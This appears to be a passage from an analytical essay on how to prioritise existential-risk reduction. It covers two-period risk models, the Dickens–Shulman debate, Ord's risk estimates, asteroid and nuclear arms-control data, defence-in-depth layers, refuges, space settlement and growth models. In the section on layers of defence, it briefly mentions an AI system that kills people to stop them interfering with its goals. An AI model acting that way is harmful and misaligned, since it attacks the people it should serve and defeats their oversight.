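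If the danger is short, reducing risk is worth more when the risk is higher, up to a point. The factor r(1 − r)^(N−1) grows with r until r reaches 1/N, which is 50 percent for a danger lasting two centuries and 10 percent for one lasting ten. If the danger lasts two centuries and the later risk is 0.01 percent, a 10 percent cut is worth about 20v when the present risk is 2 percent and 160v when it is 20 percent. People who think the present is unusually dangerous mostly expect the danger to be brief. The ordinary intuition that higher risk makes reducing it more valuable is then right, provided they are also right about the safety that follows, which Thorstad doubts.

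But a long future also makes reducing later risk more valuable, so near-term work can be highly valuable without being the better choice. The next table uses the same formulas to compare a 10 percent cut in risk over different periods, again assuming a risk of 20 percent per century while the danger lasts.

| Centuries in which risk falls by 10 percent | Danger lasts 2 centuries, then 0.01 percent | Danger lasts 10 centuries, then 0.1 percent |
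|---|---|---|
| This century only | 160v | 2.8v |
| Every dangerous century | 324v | 30v |
| Every century after the danger | 711v | 12v |

In the two-century case, cutting this century's risk raises the chance of surviving the century from 80 to 82 percent, a relative improvement of 2.5 percent. A permanent cut in the later risk makes the safe period 11 percent longer, so it is worth more than four times as much, even though the later risk is tiny. In the ten-century case, cutting the risk throughout the dangerous period raises humanity's chance of surviving it from 10.7 to 13.7 percent, which is worth more than twice as much as a permanent cut afterwards. A measure that lasts only a thousand years can therefore be worth more than a permanent one that starts after the dangerous period has ended.

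The large figures for later cuts depend on the model's questionable assumption that later risk never falls below q. Under that assumption, extinction is certain in the end, and every later cut postpones it. If later risk instead adds up to a small total, there is little left to cut.

### Dividing the future in two

A simpler model avoids this assumption by leaving open how much risk the later centuries add up to. Let R₁ be the cumulative risk in the near term, say this century. Let R₂ be the cumulative risk over all later time, provided humanity gets that far. The chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe is then

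S = (1 − R₁)(1 − R₂).

The "trivial model", as Ord called it, multiplies the value of a fully realised future by the chance of achieving it. Sittler objects that this gives no credit for partial success, because a catastrophe after a million good years counts the same as one tomorrow. Sittler also warns that people who use such a model easily confuse the total risk with the risk this century. Writing the two down separately at least prevents that mistake.

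| R₁ | R₂ | S | Gain from halving R₁ | Gain from halving R₂ | Gain from halving both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 1/6 | 69.4% | 6.9 points | 6.9 points | 14.6 points |
| 10% | 90% | 9% | 0.5 points | 40.5 points | 43.3 points |
| 20% | 5% | 76% | 9.5 points | 2 points | 11.8 points |

When the two risks are equal, halving either has the same effect. When they differ, halving the larger one is worth more, sometimes far more. With a near-term risk of 10 percent and a later risk of 90 percent, even eliminating the near-term risk would add only one percentage point to humanity's chance of surviving both, because humanity would still probably fail later.

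The two kinds of work also make each other more valuable. Cutting near-term risk by a fraction f adds fR₁(1 − R₂), so its value is proportional to the chance of surviving the later risk. In the table's second row, halving R₁ is worth 0.5 points if later risk stays at 90 percent, but 2.75 points if later risk is halved to 45 percent. Likewise, cutting later risk by a fraction f adds fR₂(1 − R₁), which falls to zero as near-term catastrophe approaches certainty, because later safeguards help only if people survive to use them.

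The 40.5-point gain from halving R₂ can be far harder to achieve than the 0.5-point gain from halving R₁. Suppose the later risk of 90 percent comes from ten centuries at about 20.6 percent each, with safety afterwards. Halving the total means reducing each century's risk to about 5.8 percent. Halving the risk in just one century adds only 1.2 points, though this is still more than the gain from halving the near-term risk. Thorstad makes a related criticism of Bostrom's argument that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least as much as saving a hundred million lives. Bostrom's calculation works only for the total risk over the whole future, and Thorstad doubts that people today have much control over that.

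The two risks are also linked. Delaying a dangerous technology until next century lowers R₁ and raises R₂, and S stays the same unless people use the extra time to make the technology safer. Estimates of near-term benefit that ignore such shifts are too high, because they include danger that was only postponed.

### Dickens's essay and Shulman's reply

The number pairs in the first two rows come from an exchange about *Should We Prioritize Long-Term Existential Risk?*, an essay Michael Dickens posted on the EA Forum in August 2020. Dickens argued that people should try to keep existential risk low over the long term, not only over the next century.

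In the essay's example of a 50 percent risk per century, halving the risk adds two centuries to humanity's average survival, and halving it again adds four. Halving is therefore worth more when risk is already low, so if later centuries will be safer than this one, their risk looks like the better target. This reasoning holds only if the cut applies in every century. According to a footnote in the essay, the value of halving the risk in a single century doesn't depend on how high that risk is. A commenter added that if "risk" means the total over all time, halving is worth more when risk is high. Halving a total risk of 10 percent raises the chance of survival by five percentage points, compared with half a point for a total risk of 1 percent. A safer future thus supports Dickens's conclusion only if enough risk remains in it to be worth reducing.

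Dickens's other main premise is that most present efforts reduce risk only for a while. Nuclear disarmament treaties, for example, probably reduce risk, but treaties break down. Dickens gave this premise about 60 percent confidence and described it as more intuitive than empirical. He acknowledged that safe AI might be an exception if it went on to minimise every other risk. As a remedy, he proposed institutions designed to look after future generations.

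Dickens's stated probabilities are more cautious than the thesis. Dickens gave a three-in-four chance that the effective altruism community underrates long-term risk reduction, but only a one-in-three chance that extra work on it does more good per dollar than extra work on short-term risk. Dickens also gave a one-in-three chance that institutional reform is the best way to reduce long-term risk. When one commenter found this combination puzzling, another explained that a cause can be underrated and still not be the best. For example, its true score might be 80 while people treat it as 50 and the best alternative scores 100. Dickens agreed, and added that a one-in-three chance of being the better cause is high enough to justify much more research into the comparison.

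Shulman, who also objected in the comments to constant rates, replied with numbers adapted from *The Precipice*, a risk of one in six this century and one in six for the rest of history. On those numbers, humanity will probably stabilise if it survives this century. Later risk then reduces the value of preventing a catastrophe now by between a sixth and a third, which Shulman thought significant but too little to reverse the priority. Part of the later risk comes from critical technologies, such as artificial general intelligence, that may arrive after 2100. If they arrive sooner and humanity survives them, the later risk will be smaller.

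Dickens accepted that near-term work is almost certainly more cost-effective on these numbers, but also considered a split of 10 percent this century and 90 percent afterwards. If near-term work helps only this century and institutional reform helps in all later ones, reform is probably more cost-effective, though Dickens thought these conditions were not very likely to hold.

That concedes more than the two-period model requires. If the two periods carry equal risk, halving either risk adds the same 6.9 percentage points to the chance of survival, so near-term work can be better only if people are more able to reduce near-term risk. That is plausible, since they can study existing pathogens and arsenals, but it doesn't follow from Ord's estimates.

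Shulman's other argument was about uncertainty. If a long run of separate dangers makes extinction almost certain, the future has little expected value, so the cases that matter most are those where substantial danger leads to lasting safety. Suppose R₁ is 10 percent and R₂ is equally likely to be 90 percent or one in six. Halving R₁ then adds an average of 2.3 percentage points to the chance of surviving both periods, and nearly nine-tenths of that gain comes from the safer possibility. The gain is almost five times what it would be if R₂ were certain to be 90 percent. But halving R₂ in both cases would add an average of 24 points, mostly from the more dangerous possibility. Uncertainty therefore makes near-term work look much better than a confident pessimist would think, and still leaves open whether anyone can lower later risk if it is severe.

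### Leaving it to later generations

In the same comments, Pablo Stafforini offered a different argument for near-term work. He proposed that each generation should reduce only the risks that it alone can influence and leave the rest to its successors. People in the twenty-third century won't be able to prevent a catastrophe in the twenty-first, but they will be able to work on the dangers of their own time, and they will know more about those dangers than we do. The advice suits people who are clueless about the distant effects of their actions, because they can follow it without predicting those effects.

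Such a relay can achieve as much as a permanent safeguard. If the risk would otherwise be 20 percent in every century and each generation halves the risk in its own century, humanity gains 5v, the same as from one permanent 50 percent cut. But every generation has to do its part. Sittler reports Ord's reason for thinking they might. If reducing extinction risk is clearly worth doing, people may eventually be convinced of this and do it systematically, whatever the present generation does. This would make the future safer and so raise the value of surviving to reach it.

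Dickens thought the argument for leaving work to later generations favoured saving money over spending it on short-term risk. If long-term risk reduction is more effective but nobody yet knows how to do it, donors can invest now, and later people can spend the larger sum once they know how. A footnote in Dickens's essay gives a more formal version, using a model in which a proportional cut in risk has the same value in any century. In that model, money that earns a positive return will buy more risk reduction later than it does now.

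Stafforini answered that, without enough work on short-term risk, there may be no later generations to spend the investment. Shulman likewise pointed out that a catastrophe this century would destroy both the savings and any institutions or movements built for later use. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad concludes more generally that high risk weakens the case both for saving resources for the future and for reducing risk.

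The objection is correct, but a similar one applies to near-term work. If the risk in each period is one in six, there is a one-in-six chance that savings will go to waste because nobody survives to spend them, and the same chance that near-term work will go to waste because a later catastrophe destroys what it saved. In the two-period model these losses cancel when R₁ and R₂ are equal. Savings that double before anyone spends them then do twice as much good as near-term spending, provided a dollar buys the same proportional cut in risk in either period.

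That proviso is the weak point in the case for saving. Later generations may be much richer and already spending heavily on their own safety, so an inherited fund would add little. Their risks may also be so low that further cuts are difficult. Dickens thought that cutting risk by a given proportion probably gets harder as risk falls, whereas the difficulty is constant in the models that favour saving. A donor who saves is betting that safety work will be short of money in the future, which is more plausible over the next few decades than over the next few centuries.

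### What each side has to assume

The choice can be put as a comparison of odds. Suppose a dollar can cut near-term risk by a fraction k₁ or later risk by a fraction k₂. Near-term work is better if

k₁ × R₁/(1 − R₁) is greater than k₂ × R₂/(1 − R₂).

On Shulman's numbers, the odds of near-term and long-term catastrophe are equal, so near-term work is worth more if near-term risk is even slightly easier to cut. On Dickens's alternative numbers, a dollar would have to achieve a proportional cut in near-term risk 81 times as large as in long-term risk to be worth as much. If near-term risk is 20 percent and later risk is 5 percent, long-term work would need to be nearly five times as tractable to be worth more.

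The strongest case for near-term work thus depends on humanity having a good chance of safety once the present danger has passed. Sittler describes two possible futures. In the first, most risk comes from a few causes, such as pandemics and wars between great powers, and if humanity survives for long, it has probably dealt with them. In the second, people keep inventing new technologies without knowing which will be fatal, and each one brings a separate risk. Even a limited number of inventions could make survival unlikely. If humanity has to get through 500 technologies with a 1 percent risk each, its chance of surviving them all is under 1 percent.

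The case for near-term work doesn't depend entirely on that forecast. A catastrophe would also kill people who are alive now. Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that the case for preventing one does not rest on longtermism, because a government can reach much the same conclusion with the standard cost-benefit analysis it applies to other policies. Someone who believes that a later catastrophe is likely could therefore still support near-term work, but they would have to compare it with other ways of helping people today and could no longer appeal to the value of an enormous future.

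The case for long-term work requires that later risk be substantial, that present action can lower it, and that the effects last. Thorstad and Dickens both think the effects of most current efforts fade. Thorstad sees this as a reason to count only the benefits in nearby centuries, while Dickens sees it as a reason to look for something more durable. The case is easier to make if some choices become very hard to reverse. *Beyond Existential Risk*, from the research organisation Forethought, argues that values, institutions and the distribution of power could be locked in during the coming century, and that events other than existential catastrophes can have effects on astronomical timescales. If so, people today might have an influence over later risk that their successors will lack. The argument for leaving later risk to later generations would then fail for the locked-in choices, because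 it would be too late to change them by the time the danger arrived.

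## What do specific measures and general resilience achieve?

To choose between near-term and long-term work, people need some idea of how much risk a measure removes and how long the improvement lasts. Both depend on where the risk comes from. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord gave the best-known breakdown, estimating the chance that each source would cause an existential catastrophe within a hundred years.

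| Source | Ord's 2020 estimate for the next 100 years |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen man-made dangers | 1 in 30 |
| Other man-made dangers | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| "Naturally" arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
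| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1 million |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1 billion |
| All natural dangers | 1 in 10,000 |
| All dangers | 1 in 6 |

"Other man-made dangers" include permanent dystopia, nanotechnology and extreme scientific experiments. Ord leaves natural pandemics out of his total for natural risks because air travel and modern medicine have changed how diseases spread.

These estimates are one person's judgements, and Ord wrote that each could easily be three times too high or too low. Michael Aird's *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* (2020) finds even that range surprisingly narrow for such a subject, though there are data and established models for asteroids. Thorstad cites a similar total from a 2008 conference in Oxford, whose participants gave a median estimate of 19 percent for human extinction by 2100. The agreement is weak support, since people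 in a small field may be anchoring on one another's numbers.

In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord described how the risks had changed but gave no new figures. Most of his earlier figures were rounded to the nearest factor of ten, and none of the risks had changed by that much. He said that climate risk had fallen, nuclear risk had risen, and the risks from pandemics and AI had changed in many ways with no clear overall direction.

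Estimated climate risk fell for two reasons. People made the world safer by moving emissions away from the worst scenario. Climate scientists also narrowed their estimate of how much warming a doubling of carbon dioxide would likely cause, from between 1.5 and 4.5 °C to between 2.5 and 4 °C, which lowered the estimated chance of extreme warming without changing the climate itself.

### Removing one danger

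Suppose the total existential risk is one in six, and one source, independent of the rest, carries a 10 percent risk. Humanity's chance of surviving every danger is 5/6, which is its chance of surviving that source (9/10) times its chance of surviving all the others. Its chance of surviving the others is therefore (5/6)/(9/10), or about 92.6 percent. Eliminating the one source would leave a risk of about 7.4 percent.

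The total falls by 9.3 percentage points instead of 10 because in some of the cases where this danger would have struck, another would have struck anyway. Eliminating a smaller source of risk lowers the total much less. The total would be 13.8 percent without engineered pandemics and 16.6 percent without nuclear war. Eliminating every natural danger would lower it from 16.67 to 16.66 percent.

The uncertainty in Ord's figures is larger than most of these differences. If the source that contributes 10 percent contributes three times as much, and the rest stay the same, the total is 35 percent. If it contributes a third as much, the total is 10.5 percent. The sources are also unlikely to be fully independent. For example, preventing a war between great powers would reduce more than one of the risks in the table.

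The row for unforeseen dangers shows the limits of tackling dangers one at a time. If people permanently eliminated every identified danger, but unforeseen ones still posed a 1 in 30 chance of existential catastrophe per century, humanity would last 30 centuries on average and have about a 3 percent chance of lasting 10,000 years. People could improve those odds only by spotting new dangers early enough to target them, or by having protection that works whatever the danger is. Aird very tentatively suggests that Ord's numbers might justify more emphasis on improving institutional decision-making and on research into priorities.

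### How long gains last

Asteroids come closest to being a danger that people have measured and largely dealt with. In 1998 the US Congress ordered NASA to search for near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across, roughly the size at which an impact would be a global catastrophe. Astronomers then knew of about 200 of them, or roughly 20 percent, according to Astronomy magazine (2025). NASA now lists 874 and estimates that 50 remain to be found, so the surveys have found about 95 percent.

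In *The Precipice*, Ord estimated a chance of about 1 in 6,000 that an asteroid between one and ten kilometres across hits the Earth in an average century. None of the asteroids of this size found so far is on course to hit the Earth in the next hundred years. If the danger comes only from the 5 percent not yet found, the chance for this century is about 1 in 110,000. Ord's figure for existential catastrophe is only one in a million because most such impacts would leave survivors who could rebuild. indy100's *Scientists warn humanity has a '1 in 6' change of dying out* reports Jean-Marc Salotti's 2022 estimate of one in 300 million for an extinction-level impact.

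People learned from the asteroid search that they had been safer than they knew, as they did from the narrower range for warming, but the search didn't change any asteroid's path. The orbits astronomers calculate today will still be a good guide in fifty years, even if the telescopes close. They eventually go out of date because small errors grow each time an asteroid passes a planet. Comets from the outer solar system are a separate gap in this knowledge, because astronomers usually see them only shortly before they arrive.

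Progress on smaller asteroids has been slower. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90 percent of those more than 140 metres across by 2020. NASA has found 11,373, about 45 percent of the total, and estimates that 14,000 remain undiscovered. A space telescope called NEO Surveyor should reach the 90 percent target within 10 to 12 years of operation. But funding constraints raised its estimated cost from $1 billion to $1.6 billion and delayed its planned launch from 2026 to 2028, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025). The delay hardly affects existential risk, because asteroids of this size threaten cities and regions rather than all of humanity.

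Eradication removed the risk of natural smallpox. The last natural infection occurred in 1977, and the World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980. The virus has no animal host from which it could return, so natural smallpox stays gone without further effort. Preventing its return from a laboratory still takes effort. One laboratory in the United States and one in Russia still hold the virus, and in 2018 Canadian researchers published their synthesis of horsepox, a close relative, from DNA fragments ordered from a company. Countries have also stopped routine vaccination, so most people alive today have no immunity, and a deliberate release might do more harm now than in 1970.

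The main legal barrier to such a release is the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975. It has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous bioweapons programme for years after joining as an original party. Eradication thus replaced a natural danger with a smaller man-made one that somebody has to guard against indefinitely.

Nuclear arms control has produced large reductions that are much easier to undo. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a count that is kept up to date, puts the world's nuclear warheads at a peak of about 70,300 in 1986 and about 12,187 at the start of 2026, a fall of 83 percent that mostly came in the 1990s. The total is still falling only because the United States and Russia are dismantling warheads they retired earlier. The number available for military use has begun to rise. *World nuclear forces*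 (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that it was about 9,745 in January 2026, roughly 130 more than a year before.

New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic weapons, expired on 5 February 2026, leaving those weapons without a treaty cap for the first time since 1972. It had allowed each side to deploy up to 1,550 strategic warheads on 700 missiles and bombers. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* describes how the treaty broke down. Russia stopped exchanging data in 2023, and the United States then did the same. Russia still apparently stayed close to the limits, although it may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during 2024. In September 2025 it offered to observe the limits for another year without verification. President Trump said this sounded like a good idea but apparently gave no formal answer before the treaty expired.

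No replacement was in sight by late 2026. In August, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) that Washington wanted a better agreement that included China, and that the two governments were not talking. In November, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), the leaders of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but set no date for it and announced no arms-control negotiations. China has always refused three-way talks on reductions because its arsenal is much smaller. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, in *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), expects the number of nuclear weapons worldwide to start rising in the coming years after its long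 decline.

Rebuilding nuclear arsenals after a treaty ends takes time. The United States could load stored bombs and cruise missiles onto its bombers within days or weeks, but adding warheads to its submarines would take many months, and reopening missile silos would take several years. If the United States and Russia filled their existing missiles and bombers to capacity, their deployed arsenals could nearly double, though the Federation of American Scientists considers that highly unlikely. A return to 70,000 warheads would take far longer. But even dismantling warheads is not entirely permanent, since the United States keeps about 20,000 plutonium cores from old warheads in storage in Texas.

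Some of these gains would last even if everyone stopped working on the problem tomorrow. Natural smallpox would stay extinct, and the large asteroids would stay on their known orbits. But a cap on warheads lasts only while governments renew it, and laboratory security lasts only while people enforce it. The largest risks in Ord's table mostly require such continued effort, because people can't unlearn how to engineer a pathogen. Keeping such a risk low for many centuries would take the kind of relay between generations that Stafforini proposed.

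Protective measures are more likely to last if they are also useful in ordinary years. Ord is enthusiastic about air filtration and germ-killing ultraviolet light in shared buildings, which would also reduce colds and flu. A school that installs filters has a reason to maintain them even if no engineered pandemic comes. Nuclear diplomacy offers no similar everyday benefit. Ord reports that the MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about 45 percent of the funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, withdrew from the field, and that experts had to leave for other careers.

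### Three layers of defence

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, set out in full the layers of defence that Cotton-Barratt also discussed with 80,000 Hours. Their approach doesn't begin with a list of dangers, and it has three layers. Prevention makes it less likely that a catastrophe starts. Response makes it less likely that a catastrophe becomes global, and resilience makes it less likely that a global catastrophe kills everyone or leaves survivors who can never recover. The probability that a danger causes extinction is the product

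p = c × g × e.

Here c is the chance that the danger causes a catastrophe, g is the chance that the catastrophe then becomes global, and e is the chance that the global catastrophe ends in extinction.

Suppose that c is 20 percent, g is 50 percent and e is 2 percent. The risk of extinction is then 0.2 percent, and halving any of the three lowers it to 0.1 percent. Taking one percentage point off c, however, lowers the risk only to 0.19 percent, while taking one point off e halves it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore recommend asking which probability people can halve the most times with the money they have.

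A probability close to 100 percent is usually hard to halve. If a large asteroid strikes, the damage is global almost at once, so g, the probability that the disaster becomes global, is close to one, and money spent on response would be wasted. The money should go to prevention, by finding and deflecting asteroids, and to resilience, for instance by securing food production. When each layer has a decent chance of stopping a danger, the first improvements to a layer tend to be the cheapest, so a large budget is best spread across all three. A small budget may be best spent entirely on one layer.

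The framework also shows why one danger may need several kinds of defence. An engineered pandemic released by terrorists is malicious in origin, grows from person to person and reaches everyone because people carry it. A nuclear war that begins with a false alarm is an accident, and it becomes global in very few steps because a few people control so many weapons. It might then kill survivors by making it too cold to grow food. Better early-warning systems would prevent the nuclear war but not the pandemic, while an isolated community with its own food could survive either.

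Later layers thus tend to cover more dangers. Prevention usually requires knowing how a catastrophe would begin, while a food supply that doesn't need sunlight works the same way after an asteroid impact, a volcanic eruption or a nuclear war. For an unforeseen danger, general habits such as careful risk management and regular scanning for new threats can strengthen prevention a little, but most of the remaining protection has to come from response and resilience.

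Resilience is weakest against a deliberate attacker, who can anticipate where people will try to survive. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues count an AI system that kills people to stop them from interfering with its goals as such an attacker. This limitation is serious if Ord's figures are right. If general resilience halved the risk from everything except AI, the total would fall from 16.7 to 13.3 percent, whereas halving the AI risk alone would lower it to 12 percent. The framework also covers only extinction, not a stable dystopia, which a food store or a bunker would do little to prevent.

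The formula p = c × g × e is always correct, because g and e are defined as the chances given that the earlier layers have failed. But changing one number can affect the others. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of travel restrictions during a pandemic, which slow the disease but might also slow research on a treatment. One disaster can also disable the defences against the next. The deadliest accident in aviation, a runway collision between two planes, followed a terrorist attack at another airport. Planes diverted by the attack had crowded the taxiways, so crews could not use the usual separate routes.

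Success in one layer may even weaken another. Before Covid, Ord thought very highly of the World Health Organization and the US Centers for Disease Control, but they did not live up to his expectations. One explanation he has heard is that they had the necessary skills a generation earlier but lost them over decades of hardly needing them. If that is right, better prevention could leave those working on the later layers out of practice, and halving c would reduce the total risk by less than half.

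### Refuges and food

Refuges are places where a small group could outlast a global catastrophe and start again. Karim Jebari proposed in 2015 that they should be underground, isolated, self-sufficient and always occupied. Constant occupation would help against a disease with a long incubation period, because people who entered an empty shelter after the alarm might already be infected. Beckstead argued the same year that new refuges would add little, since isolated peoples, submarine crews and existing shelters already provide some of the same protection.

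The disagreement is about how often a refuge would survive when everything else had failed. A refuge that survived in half of those cases would halve e, and therefore the risk of extinction, no matter how small e was. But in those cases the catastrophe has already reached every remote island, submarine and bunker, so it would probably reach a similar refuge. If the refuge survived in only one case in twenty, it would cut the risk by 5 percent. A new refuge is therefore worth most if it differs from existing ones in some way that matters, such as having supplies for decades.

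A secure food supply is a less exotic form of resilience. Asteroids, large eruptions and nuclear war could all fill the upper atmosphere with dust or soot and ruin harvests for years. Storing several years of food for eight billion people would be extremely expensive and would raise food prices while the stores were being filled. In *Feeding Everyone No Matter What* (2014), David Denkenberger and Joshua Pearce instead proposed producing food without sunlight, for example by growing mushrooms on wood or bacteria on natural gas. Knowledge of these methods could be preserved cheaply for a long time, but factories and trained workers could not, and governments would still have to cooperate enough to distribute the food.

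By Ord's estimates, these three dangers together carry an existential risk of about 0.11 percent over the century, so even perfect protection against hunger would make little difference to the total risk from known sources. If one in ten unforeseen existential catastrophes would work by destroying harvests, perfect food protection would remove another third of a percentage point, three times as much as it removes from the named dangers. Nobody knows the true share, so the case for food reserves as an existential safeguard depends heavily on a guess. The case that they would save a great many lives in disasters well short of extinction is much firmer.

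### Settling other planets

Some catastrophes would leave no safe place on Earth. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of a deadly burst of gamma rays that strikes the whole planet, and suggest that settlements on other planets might one day protect humanity against such events. The astronomer Milan Ćirković goes further in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* (2019), arguing that a species that stays on one planet will eventually meet a disaster that the planet can't survive, if only because the Sun is slowly getting brighter. He worries more about scepticism delaying settlement than about settlement proving dangerous.

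Thorstad replies that settlement mostly addresses natural risks, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, which Ord puts at only about 1 in 10,000 per century. If people expect a total risk of one in six, protection against these barely changes it. The two positions are compatible because they concern different periods. Over a million years, even a natural risk this small would probably be fatal, so settlement could become essential once people have brought man-made risks under control, even if it isn't a good way to survive this century.

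Pandemics are a partial exception to Thorstad's reply. A voyage to Mars takes six months or more and would act as a long quarantine, so a settlement there might escape a disease that reached everyone on Earth. Ord puts the risk from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30, hundreds of times the total natural risk. But a well-supplied island that closed its harbours could offer much of the same protection as a Mars settlement for far less money. And if everyone on Earth died, a settlement that still needed spare parts or medicines from Earth would eventually die out too.

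Settlements, like backup copies of data, help much more if they fail independently. Suppose every settlement, including Earth, has a 10 percent chance of being destroyed in a century. The table gives the chance that all are destroyed in the same century, first if each faces only local dangers, then if some of the 10 percent comes from a shared danger that would destroy them all.

| Number of settlements | No shared danger | 2 percent from a shared danger | 5 percent from a shared danger |
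|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.7% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.1% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 2.0% | 5.0% |

If settlements share no danger, each new one makes extinction ten times less likely. A shared danger limits this benefit because the total risk can never fall below the shared risk, and adding settlements after the second or third reduces the total by almost nothing. If half of the risk is shared, even a thousand settlements can only halve the total.

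Partial protection can still be worth having. With a 10 percent risk of destruction per century, a single settlement has about a 1 in 38,000 chance of lasting 100 centuries. If five settlements share a 2 percent risk per century of being destroyed together, and survivors resettle any planet that is lost, the chance rises to about 13 percent. This is a large improvement but still far from existential security.

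Ord also argues in *The Precipice* that settling other planets protects less against risks that could affect many planets. War, disease, tyranny and bad values that become permanent could spread from one planet to another, and an unaligned AI would probably threaten every planet at once. Unaligned AI, which Ord considers the largest single risk, is therefore among the risks that settlement reduces least.

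The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) that expansion into space would make catastrophe more likely. Settlements could become rivals with no common government, armed with technologies that can move asteroids. Life in sealed habitats could also make it easy for rulers to control everyone inside. Deudney would keep space activity focused on Earth's security and hold back from colonisation.

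Nobody has observed a war between planets, so there are no data to test Deudney's claim. But even a small added danger could cancel the benefit of settlement. If settlement removed only natural risk, it would reduce the total risk by 1 in 10,000 per century, and a slightly larger chance of catastrophic conflict between settlements would outweigh that. If settlers could also survive a nuclear war on Earth that would otherwise end humanity, the break-even point would rise to about 1 in 900. Proponents of settlement therefore have a stronger case if they argue that it would also protect against man-made dangers, because settlement could then reduce the total risk even if Deudney is partly right.

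### When deflection is a weapon

Asteroid deflection raises a smaller version of Deudney's problem. Carl Sagan and the astronomer Steven Ostro warned in 1994 that anyone who could push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push a harmless one towards it. Far more asteroids pass near the Earth than are on course to hit it, so an attacker would have many more to choose from than a defender would need to stop.

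Because the natural danger is so small, the objection can succeed even if misuse is unlikely. The chance that an asteroid at least a kilometre across hits the Earth this century is about 1 in 110,000. If a standing ability to deflect such asteroids had a 1 in 50,000 chance of leading someone to steer one into the Earth, developing it would make an impact more likely overall, even if it worked perfectly as a defence.

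Asteroid deflection would probably be difficult to misuse. Steering an asteroid onto the Earth takes much more precision than making one miss, the attacker would probably have to wait years for the impact, and astronomers might notice the changed orbit in time to undo it. A government that wanted to kill millions of people would already have quicker methods. That leaves a regime or group that wants to kill everyone, including itself, and it would need a space programme.

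Present technology is also far from being able to defend against the largest asteroids. In 2022 NASA's DART spacecraft hit Dimorphos, an asteroid about 160 metres across, and shortened its orbit around a larger companion by 32 minutes. The Bulgarian article *Как да спасим Земята от астероиди* (2026) quotes the astronomer David Jewitt, who calculated that giving an asteroid ten times as large the same small push would take a thousand such probes. NASA's planetary defence officer, Kelly Fast, said in February 2026 that most asteroids more than 140 metres across had not yet been located, and The Washington Times (2026) reported that humanity had no means of deflecting one at the time.

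One way to limit the danger is to build the telescopes first and postpone the deflectors. A survey is much less useful to an attacker than a working deflection system, and it can give decades of warning of a large asteroid, long enough to build a deflector for it. But without a deflector already built, people would have little defence against a comet that appeared only a year or two before impact.

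## Does economic and technological growth make humanity safer?

Some technologies, such as asteroid deflectors, can both protect people and endanger them. Economic growth pays for many of these technologies, so it isn't obvious whether faster development makes the world safer. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2020 that it does, at least in the long run, writing in *The Risks of Stagnation* that "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety".

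Aschenbrenner later rewrote the paper with the economist Philip Trammell, and its versions differ a good deal. In the 2020 version, the economy has two sectors, one for consumption and one for safety, and risk rises with consumption. In the 2024 version, there is a single level of technology, which itself raises risk, and people can lower that risk by giving up consumption. In the December 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner ask how fast technology should grow if the only aim is to minimise existential risk, and conclude that the best rate is typically above zero and may easily be high.

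### Getting through the danger sooner

In the simplest form of the model, the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, A. It is high when many people can engineer pathogens but nobody can make vaccines quickly, and lower once fast vaccines and cheap detection exist. As long as technology only advances, humanity passes through each level once.

Adding up the accumulated hazard over technology levels instead of over time gives the same total:

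∫ δ(A) dt = ∫ δ(A)/Ȧ dA.

Here δ(A) is the hazard rate at level A, and Ȧ is the speed at which technology advances. Each level adds its hazard rate multiplied by the time humanity spends there, and doubling the speed halves that time. Suppose humanity must cross a range of technology levels where the hazard rate is 0.1 percent per year. The total risk is 9.5 percent if the crossing takes 100 years and 4.9 percent if it takes 50.

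This reasoning holds even if a speed-up brings dangerous technologies sooner. People would have had to pass through the same levels of risk anyway, so a sudden ten-year leap cuts ten years of exposure out of the total. People at the time might still conclude that progress had made them less safe, because they would see the hazard rate jump.

If technology stops advancing while any risk remains, the hazard rate stays the same every year and catastrophe eventually becomes certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its state in 1924. The hazard rate may have been much lower then, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs and the early years of biotechnology again. If such setbacks kept happening, one of these repeats would presumably end in catastrophe.

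If the accumulated hazard is infinite, a temporary speed-up in growth can't prevent eventual catastrophe, because removing ten years of risk leaves the total infinite. A permanent speed-up can sometimes prevent it by making the risk fall faster. Suppose the risk per century is 1 percent divided by the technology level. If the level goes from 1 to 2 to 3 and so on in successive centuries, the risk falls too slowly for permanent survival. If it goes from 1 to 4 to 9 and so on, the accumulated hazard stays small. But if the risk per century stays above some fixed minimum however advanced technology becomes, no rate of growth is enough.

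If permanent survival is impossible, faster growth can still do harm by bringing the catastrophe forward. Suppose present technology carries a risk of 1 in 10,000 per century and all later technology carries a risk of 1 in 100. Humanity would last a million years on average if it stopped developing technology now, and about 10,000 years if it moved quickly to later technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that acceleration can shorten humanity's life expectancy in this case.

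### Why richer people buy more safety

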